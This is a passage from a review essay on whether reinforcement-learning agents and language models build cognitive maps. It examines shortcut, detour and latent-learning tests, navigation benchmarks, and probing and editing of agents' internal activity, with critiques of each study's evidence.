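The agent took the shortcuts whether its grid-like units emerged on their own or came from choices about training. The dispute matters for explaining how it did so, because Schaeffer's networks tracked their position well without grid-like units, and an agent might take shortcuts without them too. A good test would give the policy plain coordinates for itself and the goal, which a network could easily learn to subtract. Banino and colleagues compared their agent with two kinds of place-cell agent, a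 baseline and two agents with external memories, but not with an agent given plain coordinates. Their results show that the grid-like code worked better than place cells, but not that it is the only kind of code that would have worked.

### A shortcut that was sometimes open in training

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how practice with a shortcut during training affects an agent's later use of it, so their experiment tests whether agents learn to use a shortcut through practice, not whether they can infer one they have never used.

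Their maze was a square room with a long wall near the top. Above the wall ran a corridor with an invisible goal at its right-hand end. The agent always started below the wall and could reach the corridor by a long route. Part of the wall was pink, and in a share p of training episodes the program removed that part to open a shortcut. The agent saw the distance and colour of the wall along twelve lines of sight.

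At 36 points during training, Liu and Borisyuk froze a copy of each agent and tested it 50 times with the shortcut closed and 50 times with it open. All the agents quickly learned the long route. Their use of the shortcut depended on p:

| Share of training episodes with the shortcut open | Use of the open shortcut at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 50% |
| 0.3 or more | Nearly 100% |

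An agent with p = 0.1 still had a great deal of practice. Each agent trained for six million steps after it began to succeed, in episodes of at most 200 steps. That makes at least 30,000 episodes, with the shortcut open in about 3,000 of them. Surprisingly, even after this training, the agent ignored the shortcut half the time. A likely reason is that the long route worked in every episode, so ignoring the shortcut only added some time in one episode out of ten.

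Psychologists often treat a person's use of shortcuts as a sign of survey knowledge, which is much the same as a cognitive map. This inference doesn't work for these agents. The pink wall blocked the shortcut, and its colour disappeared from view when the shortcut opened. An agent could therefore learn to go the long way if it saw pink and straight up if it didn't, which requires two cached responses and no knowledge of distances. The goal never moved, so the weights could store both routes.

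Liu and Borisyuk also examined the agents' internal activity, and the results fit this explanation. Early in training, many units responded to the corner that contained the goal. Later, fewer did, and more responded to the entrance of the long route. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that the goal's exact position became less useful once the agents had learned the routes.

The agents' units came to respond consistently to particular places early on, at about the time the agents mastered the long route, and this changed little afterwards. The agents' use of the shortcut kept improving for much longer, so they did not lack information about position. Their sensitivity to the pink wall developed along with their use of the shortcut. At first the agents that saw the wall most often were the most sensitive to it, but by the end the agents that used the shortcut most were more sensitive.

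The activity of the whole layer also differed according to whether the agent was going to the shortcut or to the long route, even where the two paths overlapped. The difference remained when the researchers made every agent follow the same recorded movements, so it did not come only from changes in the agents' own behaviour. Liu and Borisyuk interpret it as a representation of the planned route. However, the layer has a memory, and two paths through the same spot usually involve different headings and different recent views, so some of the difference could come from where the agent had been and what it had seen.

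They propose showing people a few shortcuts before testing them in a similar maze, and predict that the first few demonstrations will make the largest difference. That would be a useful study of learning, but it would no longer test novel shortcuts. Such a test would need agents trained with p = 0, and the study had none. The wall would also have to keep its colour when it opened, or change colour at random, so that the agents could not use colour as a signal.

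### Newer tests

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, tested a small transformer on shortcuts. They meta-trained it on many versions of an open 5-by-5 grid, each with squares of a new appearance. In each version, the model received a record of random exploration and had to choose the best next move from a given square. Its weights stayed fixed during the tests, so it could learn the arrangement of the new squares only from its context.

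In the shortcut test, the record contained a single roundabout path from the start to the goal. The model took the shortest route in more than 60% of tests, often across squares that did not appear in the record. Random moves would produce the shortest route about 2% of the time.

Fang and Rajan also worked out how the model probably did it, which is unusual for a shortcut study. A probe could read the current square's coordinates and the angle to the goal from the model's activity. When the researchers blocked the model's access to its memories of the squares between the current position and the goal, it still chose well. It chose worse when they blocked memories of squares near the current position or near the goal. A planner that searches along a route would need the squares in between, so the model seems to have computed a direction and moved that way. It learned this strategy, called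 vector navigation, without a goal code designed by engineers.

Still, the model had less to infer than one might think from the roundabout path. Every training grid had the same size and shape, and training rewarded the best move, which in an open grid always leads closer to the goal. The weights could therefore store the geometry, so the model only had to work out where each square belonged. The researchers also made nearby squares look somewhat alike, which helped because a square missing from the record could still resemble neighbours that were in it.

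The same kind of model learned a different method in mazes that branch like a tree, where the straight-line direction to the goal does not show the route. It marked its memories of steps on the path between the root of the tree and the goal, and when it was off that path, it moved back towards the root. So the model learned whatever method was sufficient in its training mazes, rather than having a general tendency to use vectors. Vectors were sufficient in an open grid because an agent there never has to move away from the goal.

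Some studies use "shortcut" more loosely. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports that recurrent agents in random 10-by-10 mazes took roundabout routes before finding shortcuts around obstacles. The agents were still moving through the maze as they improved, so they could have discovered the shorter routes by trying them. This is evidence of fast learning within an episode, but a planner with a graph map could also find shorter routes after exploring enough corridors.

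An agent can also know a good deal about distance and still be unprepared for a new opening. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, trained a planner on random walks through mazes. For any two places x and y and any number of steps τ, it estimates

log (probability of being at y, τ steps after x / how common y is overall)

The planner predicts the result of each possible move and chooses one that makes reaching the goal more likely. Kong and colleagues prove that, for an idealised random walk over short times, this likelihood depends on the distance an agent would have to travel around the walls. A nearby place on the other side of a wall therefore counts as far away.

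Such a planner should be good at getting around walls that block a vector navigator. But if someone makes a gap in a wall after training, the planner's scores still reflect the distance around the old wall, so it has no reason to go through the gap, whereas the vector navigator would go straight through.

A single maze could separate these abilities. The agent first learns a long route to the goal. The experimenter then lets it see, from the far side, that a corridor pointing straight from the start to the goal is a dead end. Next, the experimenter opens that corridor at the start, along with a second new corridor that points slightly less directly at the goal. On its first choice, a vector navigator should enter the dead end, and a planner with only a graph map should keep to the long route. An agent with a metric map that includes the walls would have reason to try the second corridor.

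## Do language models and other sequence models pass these tests?

A sequence model reads a string of symbols and predicts the next one, so an experimenter has to turn the maze into a string to test the model. One way is to write out routes and train the model on them. In the five-place maze, the short route could become "S, G, north, east, end", which gives the start, the destination, the turns and a word for stopping. The trained model then receives a new start and destination and continues the string. It has to rely on whatever its weights hold about the layout.

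The other way is to describe the maze in the prompt as a graph, with one sentence for each link, such as "a door leads from S to A", "a door leads from S to B" and "a door leads from A to G". To block a door, the experimenter adds a sentence such as "the door from A to G is now locked". The model's weights stay fixed, so it learns this maze only within the episode.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

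In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The underlying street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but they did not give the models this map.

The first of three training sets gave the shortest route for each ride. The second varied street lengths at random, as traffic might, and gave the shortest route under each variation. The third consisted of random walks.

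For pairs of places that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid, meaning that every turn followed a real street and the route ended at the destination. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers then added forced turns. At each step, with a fixed probability, their program replaced the model's choice with a randomly chosen legal turn, and the model had to carry on from there. These are the shares of routes that were still valid:

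| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

When the program instead forced the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the random-walk model's score fell to 93% with a 50% chance of a forced turn and to 51% with a 75% chance.

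The shortest-route model did worse in the second row than it appears to have done. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, going by the size of the data set. If one turn in a hundred is forced, about 68% of routes that long will contain no forced turns. The model completed 69% of its routes when the forced turns were random and 66% when they were the lowest-ranked ones, so it apparently failed on most routes that contained even one forced turn.

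Vafa and colleagues call this a detour test, but unlike in Tolman and Honzik's test, no route is closed. The model only has to recover from a forced turn, which it could do without planning. A Q-learner with stored values for each destination would pass if it had practised from every intersection, because it could look up the best turn at each one. The shortest-route models therefore failed a test that cached responses can pass. One reason may be that shortest routes never contain unnecessary turns, so the forced turns produced a kind of sequence that was absent from these models' training data.

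### The street map recovered from the routes

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They collected routes between 6,400 pairs of places, and a program added streets to fit those routes, using real streets wherever it could. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one.

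"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that checking whether a model's next move is legal is too easy a test. Suppose two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for a thousand. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

Vafa and colleagues' stricter test compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are possible after either route, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones for both. A perfect map would score 1, but the random-walk model scored 0.50 and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

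### Did the model lack a map or lose its place?

In reply, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reruns the taxi task with test routes that require no longer planning than the training routes did, so that a failure to plan far ahead isn't mistaken for a faulty map. It also finds that deeper networks do much better, while wider ones hardly improve.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) give a fuller reply in *World Modeling in Transformers*, where they examined the random-walk model's internal activity. They found a distinct pattern for nearly every intersection and could read the taxi's position from these patterns. When they replaced the pattern for the current intersection with the pattern for one next to the destination, the model usually chose the turn that would have been right from there. They could also predict the next intersection from the patterns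 and a chosen move, and were correct in 89% of cases.

The routes implied such a strange map because the model sometimes made turns that were legal at a different intersection from the one it had reached. In training, a random walk typically started nine moves from its destination, but the pairs used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. Late in a long ride that was still far from its destination, the pattern for the current position became faint and patterns for other intersections interfered with it, which led to the wrong turns. Forced turns often put the model in the same situation.

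To test whether the model fails because it loses its place, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move. Their version of the test forced the model to take its lowest-ranked turn three times in four until it had just enough moves left to arrive. Strengthening the pattern raised success from 63% to 72%, so losing its place explains some of the model's failures, but more than a quarter of the routes still failed.

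I would not extend this defence to the other two models, given Beckmann and colleagues' own results. The models trained on shortest routes and varied shortest routes succeeded on 0% and 0.2% of routes with forced turns, and the researchers could reliably read only 13% and 17% of intersections from the models' activity. Vafa and colleagues were probably right about these two models, which were the best at finding short routes, but wrong about what the random-walk model had stored.

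The random-walk model also tracked the direction of its destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this signal, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places. It seems to have combined vector navigation with knowledge of which turns are legal, which works well in a city laid out mostly as a grid. A closed street that forced the taxi to drive away from its destination would be a better test of planning. However, the model's vocabulary contains only places, directions and the word for stopping, so its input could not describe such a closure.

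### Why random walks taught more

A random walk resembles a rat's exploration of an empty maze, since it covers the ground without favouring the way to any goal. But comparing the random-walk and shortest-route models doesn't by itself show that exploration produces maps and practice at reaching goals produces cached responses, because the random walks contained about 39 times as many symbols as the shortest routes and the model trained on them was much larger. The model trained on varied shortest routes is a fairer comparison. It was as large as the random-walk model and had about a third as much data, yet its performance also collapsed when one turn in ten was forced.

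Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast in small transformers on 4-by-4 grids. Every grid had new place names, so the models had to learn each layout within the episode. One model learned to continue random walks, and it still predicted a valid next step 98% of the time on 5-by-5 grids. Another read a walk that visited every square once and was then asked for the shortest path between two squares. It was always correct on 4-by-4 grids, but found only 3.6% of straight paths across a 5-by-5 grid. It failed every time when the walk had a different length.

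Continuing a walk is easier than producing a whole path, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The stronger evidence is that further training on exploratory random walks of various lengths raised the second model's success on the straight paths to 78%. It remained poor at longer paths, and the researchers found that it still computed its position from the list of past directions instead of forming a stable map.

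### Rooms, doors and money in CogEval

The second way of turning a maze into text suits general language models, which can read a description of a place they have never encountered. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues gave such descriptions to eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude, in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023).

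In the simplest maze, a lobby has doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds 50. The model has to say which room to enter first. The prompt then changes something:

| New information | Best first room |
|---|---|
| Room 5 now holds 100 dollars | 1 |
| Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5 | 1 |
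| "Detour": the usual door to room 6 is blocked, but a new room 7 leads to room 8 and then to room 6 | 7 |
| "Shortcut": a new door in the lobby leads to room 7, which leads directly to room 6 | 7 |

The last two changes test almost the same ability. In both, the prompt states where the new rooms lead, so a graph map is enough to solve the task and the "shortcut" is not novel.

Momennejad and colleagues used six graphs, from simple lines and trees to clusters of densely connected rooms. They also replaced the rooms with people or objects. Averaged over these versions, GPT-4 scored 55% on detours and 56% on shortcuts, while Claude scored 50% and 62%. These are poor results, since guessing among the three doors in the simplest maze would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 scored 99% on one-step paths, 82% on two-step paths and 55% on three-step paths.

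The models' errors are more informative than their average scores. GPT-4 could list which rooms were connected, yet more than 20% of its four-step plans went through a door that did not exist. Models also went in loops or took long routes to adjacent rooms. In one task with the goal in a neighbouring cluster of rooms, GPT-4 found the shortest path in none of 30 attempts at its most predictable setting.

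The models did worse on a tree of seven rooms than on parallel lines with twelve, so the size of the maze alone did not explain the failures. Momennejad and colleagues point out that descriptions of the simple mazes give each route from beginning to end, so a model can copy a route and change one step. With clusters of rooms, the prompt gives only single connections, and the model has to assemble the route itself.

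They concluded that these models had no general planning ability of their own. But when they added an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both rose to 100% on the ordinary shortcut task, so at least some of the failures came from having to answer without working the problem out in writing. The instruction did not help GPT-4 on a version with a teleportation portal, where it scored 50%.

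### Retracing a route and finding a shorter one

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) came closer to Tolman's shortcut design with a benchmark called SPACE. Each model was shown a walk through one of ten environments and then placed at the start. In one task, the walk had followed the shortest path, and the model had to retrace it. In the other, the walk had taken a roundabout route, and the model had to find a shorter one that the walk had not used.

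The score for each run was

success × (length of the shortest path / length of the path taken)

where success is 1 or 0. A model that reached the goal by a path twice as long as necessary would therefore get 50%. The models saw either first-person pictures or a small map of the area immediately around them, drawn as a picture or typed as characters.

| View | GPT-4o: retracing | GPT-4o: shortcut | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: retracing | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: shortcut |
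|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pictures | 7% | 6% | 7% | 0% |
| Local map as a picture | 24% | 26% | 15% | 14% |
| Local map as text | 28% | 27% | 27% | 20% |

The models scored badly, but their shortcut scores are weak evidence about inference because the models could hardly retrace a route they had just seen. A rat that could not run the training path would never advance to the shortcut test. The score also covers the whole run, so a model that took the shorter path by chance would get some credit.

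The multiple-choice questions are better evidence that the models lacked metric knowledge. When asked for the direction from one landmark to another, the models scored between 26% and 33% with pictures. Guessing gives 25%, and people scored 83%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues answered the question in their title with "Not yet". All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so neither this conclusion nor CogEval's covers current models.

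### Exploring and keeping notes

A language model that explores for itself also needs some record of what it has seen. In *Thinking on Maps*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the form of this record. They turned small areas of 15 cities into 20-by-20 grids of roads and landmarks. Models moved around a grid seeing only their immediate surroundings, then answered questions about directions, distances and routes.

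How a model explored had little effect on its final accuracy, while the format of its memory had much more. Route planning improved substantially when the memory listed places in the order visited or stored them as a graph. Beyond a certain point, newer and larger models did no better, according to Wei and colleagues, who argue that further progress needs better ways of representing space.

Because a graph-shaped memory helps the model, a pass is harder to interpret. If the surrounding program turns the model's observations into a list of connections, the program has built the map and the model only has to search it. A comparison with the same model given an unorganised record would test whether the model can build a map itself.

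*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had models explore several rooms of objects and then answer questions about the layout. It also tested them with a ready-made record of exploration, to separate exploring from reasoning. With pictures as input, GPT-5.2 scored 57% with the ready-made record and 46% when it explored for itself. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell less, from 61% to 57%. Simple scripted explorers covered the rooms in about nine steps, while the models took at least fourteen and learned no more.

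These studies partly resemble latent learning experiments, since the questions come after exploration. However, the models were told to learn the layout, and Blodgett's rats were not. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* instead studies learning in the weights. In its experiments on mathematics and computer tasks, models that trained first without reward and then with it improved more than models rewarded throughout. Tolman and Honzik's groups ranked in the same order, but this result provides little evidence about mazes.

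Zhang and colleagues also moved or turned some objects after the first exploration. Models often kept reporting the old positions even after observing the new ones, especially when they worked from images. An agent with this weakness could find a door locked and still plan its next route through it, because its map could be out of date even if its search were perfect.

### Current models

The newest results are much better, though none of them comes from a proper detour or novel-shortcut test. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine classic rodent experiments, including several mazes, into text. The models were not told the goal and had to discover it from rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 78.9% for rodents and 38.0% for random moves. It succeeded in every trial of an eight-arm maze with four baited arms, where the best of the smaller open models had succeeded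 in only 10%.

The comparison with rodents is loose, because Bugaud estimated the rodent figure from published experiments that used other procedures, and took each model's best result from three ways of displaying each task. The display could also show the goal, which matters more for the question of maps. In the water maze, where a rat must remember where a hidden platform is, a symbol marked the platform on the text map. A simple search program that headed for any visible goal scored 100% on such tasks, so a model could do the same without remembering anything.

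*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that agents that head for a goal before exploring the rest of a grid may be unable to know the shortest route in advance, because they see only their immediate surroundings. In its navigation tasks, GPT-5 and two other models rarely or never hit walls, while most open models hit them repeatedly.

*SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, on building and moving objects in three dimensions. The models had to judge positions from pictures and could move the camera. On some of the hardest tasks, the three strongest models averaged 65 points out of 100. Giving the models a correct high-level plan raised their average to 80, but they still had about five collisions per attempt. When they were also given exact positions, they averaged 97 and had 0.5 collisions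 per attempt.

These models therefore had some difficulty planning, but more difficulty working out exactly where things were. The tasks involve bricks and puzzles, so the result is only indirect evidence about mazes. It suggests that if a current model fails a detour in a simulated building, the experimenter should repeat the test, giving the model exact positions, before concluding that it cannot replan.

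### When the whole map is in the prompt

A model given a written map doesn't have to perceive the maze, and a current model can also reason at length or write a program. Suppose the prompt describes the five-place maze and says that the door from A to G is locked. A standard search program starts at S and lists the places one door away, A and B. It then looks one door further and finds C from B but nothing new from A. It reaches G from C, so the route is S, B, C, G. The program is about a dozen lines long, and a model can carry out the same steps in writing.

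A model that solves the problem this way has passed a test of replanning over known connections, because it did not store the route and its answer changes correctly when the goal or a door changes. It may have learned the search procedure from thousands of examples, but it still passes, since the planners in the earlier comparison also used a fixed procedure. If the model runs a program to do the search, the model and the program pass the test together, since the model's part was to translate the description into a graph and choose a suitable search.

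Models can also combine stated connections without a program. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) found that models stored relationships from a prompt mainly as separate links and joined them when a question required it. This form of storage is closer to a graph map than to a metric one.

A written map makes a poor test of latent learning, because the experimenter has already done the exploring. It also makes for an easy detour test, because the prompt mentions the locked door just before asking for a route, so the model hardly needs to notice that the door matters. A deployed agent might have used the same route fifty times and read about the closure an hour earlier. In a harder test, the model would discover the rooms one at a time and be rewarded for many trips along one route before the experimenter locked a door further along it. Running the test with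 and without written reasoning, code and a stored graph would show how much the model depends on each.

Tests also need new layouts. Momennejad and colleagues wrote their prompts so that none would be in any model's training data, but they then published them. The data for models trained since 2023 may include the puzzles and discussions of the answers.

To test for a novel shortcut, the prompt must give distances and directions but not where the new corridors lead. It could give the length and compass direction of each corridor on the route through A, then offer three unexplored corridors from S with different bearings. Searching the graph would not help, because the unexplored corridors have no known end. The model would have to work out the direction of G from S, as an agent with a metric map would, and pick the corridor that points that way. A correct answer might still come from recognising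 a geometry problem, so a better test would have the model walk the route and estimate the distances itself.

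## Does looking inside an agent show whether it has a map?

An agent that reaches the goal may have used a map, a direction or a set of stored turns, and its behaviour often fits more than one of these. With an artificial agent, researchers can also record all its internal values and look for a map or a plan in them.

### Reading and changing an agent's activity

The usual tool is a probe. A researcher runs the agent, records its internal activity along with some quantity of interest, such as its position, and trains the probe to predict the quantity from the activity. The test uses runs that the probe has not seen. If the quantity has only a few possible values, a linear probe gives each value k a score,

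score(k) = w(k) · g

where g is the list of activities and w(k) is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that value. The probe picks the value with the highest score.

A probe's success shows that the activity contains information about the quantity, but the agent may not use that information. Suppose an agent in the five-place maze receives its own coordinates and those of the goal, but chooses its turns from stored responses. At S, its coordinates are (0, 0) and the goal's are (6, 8). A linear probe can recover the exact direction of the goal by subtracting one from the other, although the agent never does this.

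A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the agent. If it receives a picture of a maze, for example, it may learn to find the route. Researchers therefore prefer small probes, and compare them with probes that read the agent's raw input or the activity of an untrained network. These comparisons test whether the agent has made the information easier to read, but not whether it uses the information.

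Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change the agent's internal activity and watch what it does. Giving Banino's agent a false goal code and silencing its units were interventions, but recording MERLIN's memory reads was not. A large change can disrupt a network in ways unrelated to maps, so an intervention also needs a comparison, such as a random change of the same size.

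### The memory of a blind agent

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to navigate simulated copies of real houses. At each step, an agent received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. Training rewarded progress towards the goal, and nothing in the network's design favoured a map.

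In houses they had never entered, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, by the measure the SPACE benchmark used for language models. A simple program that headed straight for the goal and followed any wall it hit scored 46%, even though the researchers supplied the direction to turn at each wall.

The agents had no collision sensor, but they could detect when a forward step moved them less than usual. A linear probe of an agent's internal activations identified with 98% accuracy whether its last action had ended in a collision. Using only ten of the 3,072 activations gave 96% accuracy.

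To find out how far back the agents' useful memories went, the researchers let the agents remember only their most recent steps. With a memory of one step, the agents almost never reached the goal. Their performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps, or 89 metres of travel. The agents were therefore using old information, but it need not have been a map and could have been, for example, a record of which walls they had already followed.

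In the study's best-known experiment, the researchers waited until an agent had reached the goal, then copied its memory into a second agent of the same design. The second agent, which had trained in other houses to use such memories, then travelled from the same start to the same goal with a path efficiency of 85.0%.

The jump from 62.9% to 85.0% overstates the benefit of the memory. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network that had followed the same path, scored around 72%, so the real memory accounts for only about 13 of the 22 points. Some of the other roughly nine points came from testing the second agents only on trips that the first agent had completed. Thirteen points is still a substantial benefit, and the memory helped just as much on the return trip from the goal to the start.

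Much of the improvement came from leaving out unnecessary loops. In a sample of 216 trips, 62% of the first agent's paths contained at least one loop, with an average length of about eight metres. The second agent also crossed some floor that the first had not. On trips where the first agent had been inefficient, the second was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 metres on the return. These distances are one or two steps, so the second agent was mostly cutting corners. This is modest evidence that it inferred a connection neither agent had experienced.

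The second agent is in effect a large probe. Its success shows that a suitably trained agent could use information in the memory to shorten the route. Whether the first agent would have used the information this way remains untested, since its own trip always ended at the goal.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The overlap with the true plan averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for memory from an untrained network. Some of the detail came from what the drawing network had learned about houses. When the agent had followed one wall, the drawing network often added a parallel wall to make a corridor, which it could not have done from the memory alone.

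The map was also selective, since probes that read the agent's past positions made larger errors for places it had visited on a loop. Such a map resembles Tolman's narrow strip map more than his broad one. It would handicap the agent in a latent-learning task, because the agent would remember least about places that had not helped it reach its current goal.

Two further results limit the conclusion. When the researchers trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned almost perfect routes there but failed every trip in a new house, so the map-like memory seems to develop only when the weights cannot store the layout. For agents with a depth camera, the floor plans were inconclusive. Memory from an untrained network gave slightly more overlap than memory from the trained one (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained network scored better on another measure of accuracy.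 These agents may have had no map, or may have stored something sparser, such as a graph map, and relied on the camera for the rest.

### When the probe fails but the behaviour stays

A foraging study shows more clearly how loosely a probe's results can be tied to behaviour. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built a simulated arena of 96 by 96 squares where an agent must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The agent sees only the 9-by-11 area around it. Food grows in patches that run out and slowly recover, and each new life begins in a new arena. The agent has a recurrent memory and learns by a model-free method.

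The researchers analysed the agent's behaviour much as biologists would an animal's. In a new arena, it walked in widening loops around its starting point, then began to travel directly between patches it had found. A statistical model of its choices showed that it preferred patches it had visited recently and where it had seen more food, and tended to avoid those where it had met predators. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

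Linear probes could also decode the agent's position 50 to 100 steps in the past or future from its internal activity. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the decoding of future positions as a sign of planning. However, their baseline was the agent's average displacement, which is easy to beat if the agent has regular habits. An agent that often returns to its starting point will probably move west when it is far to the east, so a probe could partly predict its future position from its current position alone. A stricter baseline would use the agent's current position and recent movements.

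The agent had also been trained to report its own position. Without this extra training, the probes' accuracy fell to chance, but the agent's movement patterns hardly changed, and its performance dropped only in large arenas. So the position signal helped with long journeys, but much of the behaviour that looked map-based did not depend on it, at least not in a form that a linear probe could read.

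Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in an article also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, suggest that whether an agent plans may not be a yes-or-no question.

### Editing a plan in Sokoban

Much stronger evidence of planning comes from an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by a model-free method on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. The network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 activations per square, and updates them three times before each move.

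The researchers defined a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. To count as planning, the agent had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and choose its moves based on those evaluations.

The researchers first trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never" if the agent would not do so. Each probe used only the 32 activations for its own square, but it predicted far better than a probe that used the board itself. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

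The arrows also changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating its plans. In one example, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have sealed off another box. After a few updates, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided this problem. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately, as we would expect if it was using the time to improve its plan. The evidence for evaluation is weaker than the evidence that plans exist and affect behaviour, because it consists mostly of examples on hand-made boards.

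That evidence comes from editing the plans. The researchers added a probe's own weights to the activity for a square:

g ← g + w(k)

Adding w(k) to g always raises the probe's score for square k, because w(k) · (g + w(k)) equals the old score plus the squared length of w(k). The higher score is therefore not evidence about the agent, and the test is whether the agent acts differently.

Each test board had a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. The researchers wrote "never" onto squares along the short route and an arrow onto the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. They tried this on 200 boards for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route, and compared the results with those from adding random weights of similar size.

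| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe's weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe's weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random edits also worked sometimes, presumably because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. But edits using the probe's weights worked much more often, especially in the third layer. The edit also specified only the start of the long route, and the agent had to supply the rest. In effect, the researchers had set a detour task by placing the block in the network instead of on the board.

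Bush and colleagues also show examples in which a wall appears or disappears partway through a puzzle and the agent revises its plan. These resemble detours and shortcuts, except that the agent always sees the whole board, so it doesn't need to remember the layout and can see where a new opening leads. The study is therefore good evidence of planning, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent keeps a map in memory.

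It does show that "model-free" can describe how an agent learned without describing how it now chooses. The researchers never gave this agent a model of the game, and training only adjusted its responses to earn more reward, but it still learned to search.

### A language model's mistaken map

An agent that takes a wrong turn may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing it using a mistaken map. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by reading a language model's map and checking the model's moves against that map.

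The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, grids typed as text, 7 to 15 squares on a side. The model saw the whole grid and reasoned in writing before choosing each move. The researchers had first tried hiding parts of the grid until the model came near them, but the model kept backtracking and walking towards known dead ends. GPT-5.1, a stronger model that newer ones have since surpassed, did the same.

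A probe used the model's activity and the coordinates of a square to predict whether the square held a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing. A small neural network was about 70% to 75% accurate, while a linear probe reached only 39% on grids where the network did best. The resulting maps were blurry. On average they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they showed walls less reliably. Accuracy fell from 75% before the written reasoning to 60% after it.

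The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The results varied a great deal with the density of walls, from open grids (0) to mazes without loops (1):

| Wall density | Moves right on the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
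|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | (no wrong moves) |
| 0.2 | 95% | 89% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 75% | 48% |
| 1 | 67% | 66% | 37% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That may be right, but I think the evidence is weaker than the average suggests. The decoded map accounts for most of the errors only where there are few walls and few errors. In the mazes, where a route takes the most planning, it accounts for little more than a third. These figures are also hard to judge without knowing how often a wrong move would be right on some other, equally inaccurate map. With only four possible moves, that could happen fairly often.

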